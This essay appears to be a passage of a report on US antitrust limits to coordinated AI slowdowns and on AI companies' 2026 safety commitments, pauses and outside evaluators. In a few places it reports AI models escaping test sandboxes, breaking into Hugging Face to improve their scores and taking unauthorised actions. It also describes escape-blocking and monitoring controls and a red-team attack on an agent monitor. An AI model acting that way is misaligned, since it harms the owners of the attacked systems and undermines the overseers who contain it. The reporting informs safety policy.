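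Companies may therefore watch one another and retaliate, as in the repeated game described earlier, if each chooses that strategy independently. American law forbids them to promise each other to follow it. This is unfortunate, because firms that can't talk will often misjudge each other's intentions.

#### Public statements that rivals answer

The law is less clear when one company publicly proposes a slowdown and the others say they like the idea. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1939, the manager of a cinema chain had written to eight film distributors, asking each to restrict what other cinemas could do with its films. Every letter named all eight, so each distributor knew its competitors had received the same request. They largely complied. The Court held that rivals can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to a common plan, even if they never discuss it with one another.

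A company can face antitrust action for inviting a rival to collude, even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, told stock analysts on a public call that his company would stop competing for its main rival's customers, but would resume the price war if the rival kept pursuing Valassis's. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, called this an unlawful invitation to collude. Valassis settled in 2006, so no court ruled on the FTC's claim. Anthropic's June 2026 promise to slow down if its rivals did has the same conditional form, but the comparison is far from exact, because the promise concerned safety rather than prices and depended on a verification system that doesn't exist.

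Competitors have more freedom to act together when they lobby the government. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when competitors ask for a law that would hurt other businesses. AI executives can therefore campaign together for a compulsory pause. They take on more legal risk if they start the pause themselves before the law passes.

#### A shared auditor

Felstead considers the shared-auditor version of coordinated pausing easier to defend than a pact among the companies, but not safe, because one firm's failed test still reduces the others' output. Having each company sign a separate contract with the auditor doesn't necessarily help. Five publishers each signed their own contract with Apple over e-book prices, and in 2015 an appeals court still found a single illegal conspiracy.

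The companies would have a better case if the auditor were independent and applied fixed, objective tests. They could reduce their legal risk much further by having the auditor stop only the company whose own model failed. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company could work this way. But a rival with a similar model that the auditor hasn't yet tested could carry on.

#### A binding pact

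A contract among the companies to stop developing or selling certain models exposes them to the most legal risk. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The companies have to promise to stop, tell one another about failed tests, verify that everyone has complied, and punish anyone who hasn't. Investigators in an ordinary cartel case may spend years looking for this kind of evidence, which here the companies would have written down themselves. Brazil's competition authority likewise targeted the audits and shared lists that the soy pact depended on.

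Verification could also weaken competition if it lets companies learn too much about one another. A company that knows when its rivals will release their next models, and at what price, has less reason to hurry or to offer a discount. The inspectors suggested earlier would limit this problem too, because they would report only whether each company has complied.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay and his rivals' endorsements of it, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent everyone in the country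 who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

The plaintiffs' main evidence is the executives' public statements on September 12. They also allege that the coordination began months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. As of October 3, the case was still at the complaint stage, and no judge had allowed the four plaintiffs to represent other subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

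The cinema case gives the subscribers a reasonable argument that the rivals accepted Amodei's invitation. But the film distributors received a specific request and carried it out. The AI executives endorsed a general aim without settling what "slow" meant, and much of Amodei's essay was about what governments should do. A court could easily decide that the executives had expressed an opinion, not made an agreement.

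The subscribers, as private plaintiffs, also have to show that the agreement injured them, whereas in a criminal case the agreement itself is the offence. OpenAI released a better and cheaper model two months after the supposed agreement, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. The subscribers could reply that progress would have been faster still without the agreement, but they would struggle to prove it. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, has also warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the companies govern its safety, which is an odd argument to make for clients whose claimed injury is that AI will improve too slowly.

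If they did prove an injury, the law would multiply it. Suppose 10 million people each paid $20 a month for a year, and a jury decided that the slowdown had made the service worth 5% less. Their loss would be

10,000,000 × $240 × 5% = $120 million.

Antitrust law triples the damages to $360 million, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one of the companies. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford this, but it might worry more about further suits, including suits by state attorneys general, and about the years its executives would spend giving evidence. Felstead argues that these prospects discourage companies from cooperating even when they would probably win in court.

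### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei foresaw the legal problem in his September essay. He wrote that the government didn't have to take part in the companies' discussions but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but could begin without a waiver.

They may both be right, because they were talking about different things. A company can strengthen its own safeguards, admit inspectors and publish its test methods without anyone's permission. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than people assume. But even the waiver Amodei described might not cover an agreed pause, since permission to discuss slowing down isn't permission to do it together. An agency also can't fully waive the law,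 because even if it promises not to sue, the subscribers in California still can.

The Trump administration was suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was greatly alarmed by companies asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He thought the regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies stop competing with one another. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By then, companies had approached both Congress and regulators about an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations.

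Critics on the left agree with Ferguson about this. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and want the safety talks to be properly structured until Washington has better leaders. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who campaigns against monopolies, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without colluding. She would rather rely on lawsuits, because investors won't fund products likely to do a lot of damage if victims can sue for it. In her view, a cartel of AI companies could escape that pressure.

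An antitrust exemption wouldn't by itself stop victims from suing, but it could make their cases harder to win. A company accused of carelessness often defends itself by showing that it followed industry practice, and companies that agree on their safeguards will all follow the same practice. Teachout's argument is weaker for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns, whether in damages or fines.

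Calling the request a ruse seems too strong in Amodei's case, since he asked for little and has opposed shielding companies from liability. Altman's reply would also be odd if he needed legal cover for a cartel. But an exemption can be dangerous even if the people who ask for it are honest. AI companies spend enormous sums on training new models because their rivals do. If they all agreed to train fewer, they would save money and could sell their existing models for longer. They would profit from a pause even if it made nobody safer, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether they wanted safety or profit.

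### What the government could change

The government could give companies more legal certainty in several ways, which differ mainly in whom they would stop from suing.

| Measure | Justice Department and FTC | State attorneys general and private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge one specific plan | Can still sue |
| Joint guidelines | Both say how they would judge such plans, but can change their minds | Can still sue |
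| Law putting safety pauses under the rule of reason | Must show that the pause is unreasonable | Must show the same, and may not get triple damages |
| Exemption for safety cooperation | Can't challenge what it covers | Can't sue under federal antitrust law over what it covers |
| Law requiring a pause | Have no illegal agreement to challenge | Have no illegal agreement to challenge |

Guidance is the quickest to provide. The Justice Department and the FTC published joint guidelines on cooperation among competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more willing to replace the guidelines than to support an exemption. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines. The International Center for Law & Economics told them that the main harm from legal uncertainty is invisible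 because it consists of projects companies never start.

Restoring the old guidelines would do little for a pause. They offered one safe zone to rivals with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another to joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. An agreement among the leading AI companies that met either condition would be useless, since most of the industry would still be racing. Felstead wants officials to explain in new guidelines when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also preferred guidance to an exemption, and some recommended business review letters. One said that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In the 1980s, for example, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety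 association with supporters to keep plastic pipes out of the association's code.

Congress could go further by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, as Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. The act puts joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss for companies that notify the government. In the example above, damages would fall from $360 million to $120 million. The act already seems to cover joint safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict what companies sell. Felstead would allow such restrictions if they responded to a specific danger, lasted a limited time and were open to review.

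That amendment might still leave companies exposed, because the engineers' case suggests that safety doesn't count under the rule of reason. Congress would have to say that it does. An outright exemption would avoid this problem. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies that exchange information about computer threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for the risks of frontier models. The draft covers exchanges of information and assistance, so it would help companies warn one another about a dangerous capability. It doesn't clearly allow them to agree to stop selling. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that, at one point in 2026, senators had secured a limited exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

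A law that ordered every frontier developer to stop when its model crossed a certain threshold would remove most of the legal difficulty. A company isn't conspiring with anyone when it obeys a law, and the government rather than the companies would decide what to withhold and for how long. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

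## What AI companies have promised together and what they have done

No American law makes AI companies slow down, so for now any joint restraint depends on whether they keep their promises. They have made joint promises since 2023, including many in the second half of 2026. Some have also interrupted training or let in outside inspectors. But the models they put on sale in November 2026 were better than expected from the earlier trend, so it is unclear how much they have slowed.

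### Promises from 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, the signers of an open letter asked AI labs for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, but no lab paused. Elon Musk was one of the signers, and he announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Trying to fix their misbehaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers could use an extra year or two much better now. He is probably right about research on misbehaving models. But governments and companies could have spent those six months working out how to verify a pause, which they still couldn't do three years later.

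In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House, none of which required them to withhold anything. The promises included testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies, counting only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was little more than 50%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. A company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it, so a zero doesn't prove that it did nothing. But competitors who depend on one another's restraint need to be able to check it, and they could not have checked whether these eleven companies were protecting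 their weights.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, made a much stronger promise. Each would decide what level of severe risk was intolerable and publish a plan for staying below it. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't stay below its limit. METR's *Updates* lists eight companies that have published safety policies, including Amazon, Microsoft and xAI.

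However, each company sets its own limit and can change it. If a company considers a 1% chance of catastrophe intolerable and then builds a model with a 2% chance, it can withhold the model or decide that 2% is tolerable. The Seoul promise made no exception for cases where competitors took bigger risks. OpenAI had added such an exception to its rules by April 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone.

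Companies can also make the same promise several times. Anthropic, which publishes an account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, says that the sets of commitments overlap considerably. A company that signs a new set may therefore be agreeing to little that it hadn't already promised.

### The summer of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for information that would help them score well.

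More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told *Fortune* that they didn't want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing.

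The comments that signatories posted, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, show that they disagreed about what should come next. They could all sign because the statement left this open. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, wanted the labs to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

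Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies within hours, and both interrupted some of their training that summer. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

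OpenAI introduced monitoring that should alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and that pauses the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test, and by default cut off most traffic from its computing clusters to the internet. It had also moved about 150 engineers from products to security since April, which is a sacrifice for a company with competitors because those engineers could have been building things to sell.

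Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He had a stake in this, since the nonprofit he cofounded, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the employees' statement. But his criticism seems right. The companies paused because their models had attacked somebody, and they resumed after repairing what they could. Pacing would also require them to slow down when nothing had gone wrong.

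### September 12

Dario Amodei wrote his September essay partly in response to the same incidents. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law prevented this. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China's.

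According to ABC News, Amodei thought the most feasible international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on limiting how fast AI can improve itself.

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. An hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right", which surprised people because his company, by then called SpaceXAI, had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work, as Berkowitz recounts.

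These endorsements committed the other companies to very little. Altman made one definite commitment, that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. A limit on progress needs a number, such as weeks of delay or an amount of computing power, and none of the three endorsements had one, so it is hard to say what would count as Musk or Hassabis breaking his word. The subscribers who sued over a supposed agreement to slow down will face much the same difficulty.

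### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The six were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for all AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day.

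*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all their reports and make sure somebody fixes the problems.

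The signatories agreed that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Three of the six companies had already disclosed incidents of roughly that kind. The accord imposes no penalty for further incidents. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

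The board committee may be the most useful part. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models first attacked other people's computers. If so, people inside OpenAI had noticed a danger, but nobody with enough power acted on it. Directors can overrule executives, though they also answer to investors who want the company to grow.

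The accord is better on outside auditing than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which took more than a decade to require it. But the AI companies have no equivalent of the nuclear regulator, which could shut a reactor when the industry's own inspectors made no progress. The accord also doesn't call for any company to slow down or withhold a model. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

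### Inspectors with badges

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun admitting embedded evaluators. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that they can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

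METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster.

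That is a respectable reason, because inspectors who published a company's best research methods would speed up the race they were supposed to slow. But when material is withheld, readers have to trust METR's judgement, and a company could hide something embarrassing by calling it a trade secret. METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it, which makes such abuse harder to conceal.

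METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

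In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and isn't independent. Some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some AI company staff. An accountant with such ties might have to turn down an audit. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has over it.

Gyges wrote this a month before the team started. METR's disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that friendship has not silenced it. The complaints about numbers and authority are still fair. Anthropic moved 25 times as many engineers to security as METR has people inside the company. And if METR discovered that Anthropic was secretly breaking a promise to pause, all it could do for now is tell people. That might be enough if rivals had agreed to respond, because cooperation in a repeated game depends on somebody exposing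 cheating quickly.

METR's published work at other companies has been narrower. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October METR described a three-week project in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. That work is useful, but a three-week project doesn't provide the ongoing access that Altman had endorsed.

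### What the companies have delayed

Anthropic and OpenAI have also held up some of their own work.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training | 2 weeks in the summer of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer of 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; a successor came out 7 weeks later |
| Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least 6 weeks, from November 2026 |
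| Anthropic | Use of a much stronger model to help build the next one | 14 days, except for safety and security work |

The 14-day wait and the embedded evaluators are among the voluntary steps in Amodei's November essay, which are meant to put his five principles for legislation into practice before any law does. Amodei calls them first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, it can presumably change them as easily as it changed its promise to pause.

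OpenAI has concentrated on making each stage of its work safer. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Research systems should stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

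OpenAI tests a model's alignment before using it internally, then monitors its behaviour closely. It adds protections against misuse when it releases the model to the public. The company also explains how it responds to incidents and discloses them. It says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

These measures should make another Hugging Face break-in less likely. But even if OpenAI can stop a model in 35 seconds, it still has to decide when it should stop one and how fast it should build the next.

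OpenAI came closer to a rule about pace in September, when it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. It wants this documentation to grow into a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and other safety-critical industries. If OpenAI applied this strictly, a training run would have to wait whenever the evidence was missing, and capabilities could not get far ahead of safety research. But for now, the company describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

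In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, whereas Amodei wants to limit how fast AI advances. Companies could obey a capability limit and still race one another until they reached it. Somebody would also have to measure the gap between people and machines, and the limit might keep rising because people who use AI become more capable themselves.

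### Whether progress has slowed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single index of how capable models are. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to the group's November 11 newsletter. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point gain would normally have taken about four months. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record.

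Buyers of these models would have seen no slowdown. But the index can't show that pacing has failed, because the companies had probably done much of the work on both models before September. Amodei announced the 14-day wait only after both were on sale. Any effect of that wait will appear in models released in 2027.

Even then the effect may be too small to notice. At 14 points a year, a six-week delay lowers the score on any given date by

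14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points.

A two-week delay lowers the index score by about half a point. The record score has just jumped by 5 points from one model to the next, so nobody could tell from the index alone whether Anthropic had waited.

It's also unclear what would have happened without the pauses. Suppose AI's help with research would have doubled the rate of progress to 28 points a year. A company that slowed down by a quarter would still improve by 21 points a year, 50% faster than the old trend. In September Amodei warned that under pacing "progress will still seem fast". He may well be right, and if so, the public can't tell from a company's products whether it is pacing itself. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed to tell, because it can look at the company's internal systems.

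The closeness of Anthropic's American rivals explains why it has not waited longer better than fear of China does. A six-week delay uses up only about an eighth to a quarter of the six-to-twelve-month lead over China that Amodei estimates. But OpenAI tied Anthropic's record in eight days, and a company with a competitor that close could lose its place at the front by pausing for a few weeks. If Anthropic and OpenAI delayed together, each could wait longer without falling behind the other.

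### Why two rivals could keep a secret together

Anthropic and OpenAI did act together on December 5, when they published their joint statement on cryptography. Each had come across the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and they told the US government first. They withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. They said the public was in no immediate danger and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought their own move to those standards forward to the first half of 2027. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

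Withholding an attack was much easier for them than slowing down. A company gains only prestige from publishing one, and a successful attack on internet security would threaten its own customers and possibly its own model weights. If publishing would gain a company 1 point in prestige and lose it 3 in damage and lost trust, each company does better to keep quiet whatever the other does. They were therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma and needed neither inspectors nor penalties.

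The secrecy also has a natural end, because the attacks will matter much less once people have moved to the newer standards, which already exist. Substitutes made CFCs easier to abandon in the same way. A pause in AI development has no such obvious end. The companies also did not have to invent a procedure, because security researchers have long told the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. Since they took no product off the market, the companies ran little of the legal risk that a joint pause would carry.

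Even if each company would have kept quiet anyway, acting together had benefits. A warning from two competitors is harder to dismiss as publicity than a warning from one. The companies could also agree on how much to reveal. If one had spoken first, the other might have revealed more to prove that it had found the weaknesses too, and any extra detail could have helped an attacker.

Their silence can't protect anyone for long, though. Two companies found these weaknesses independently, so a third probably can. If four other developers each had a 20% chance of finding them within a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The announcement may raise those odds, because everyone who reads it learns there is something to find. Defenders also learn that they need to hurry, and that warning is probably worth the risk if they act on it.

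The companies will face a harder choice when they want to sell the models that found the weaknesses. A customer might be able to get the same attack from such a model, and then Anthropic and OpenAI would gain nothing by having kept their own notes secret. They would have to make the models refuse reliably or keep them off the market until enough people had changed their cryptography. Both companies would lose sales by withholding the models, and each would wonder whether the other was about to release first.
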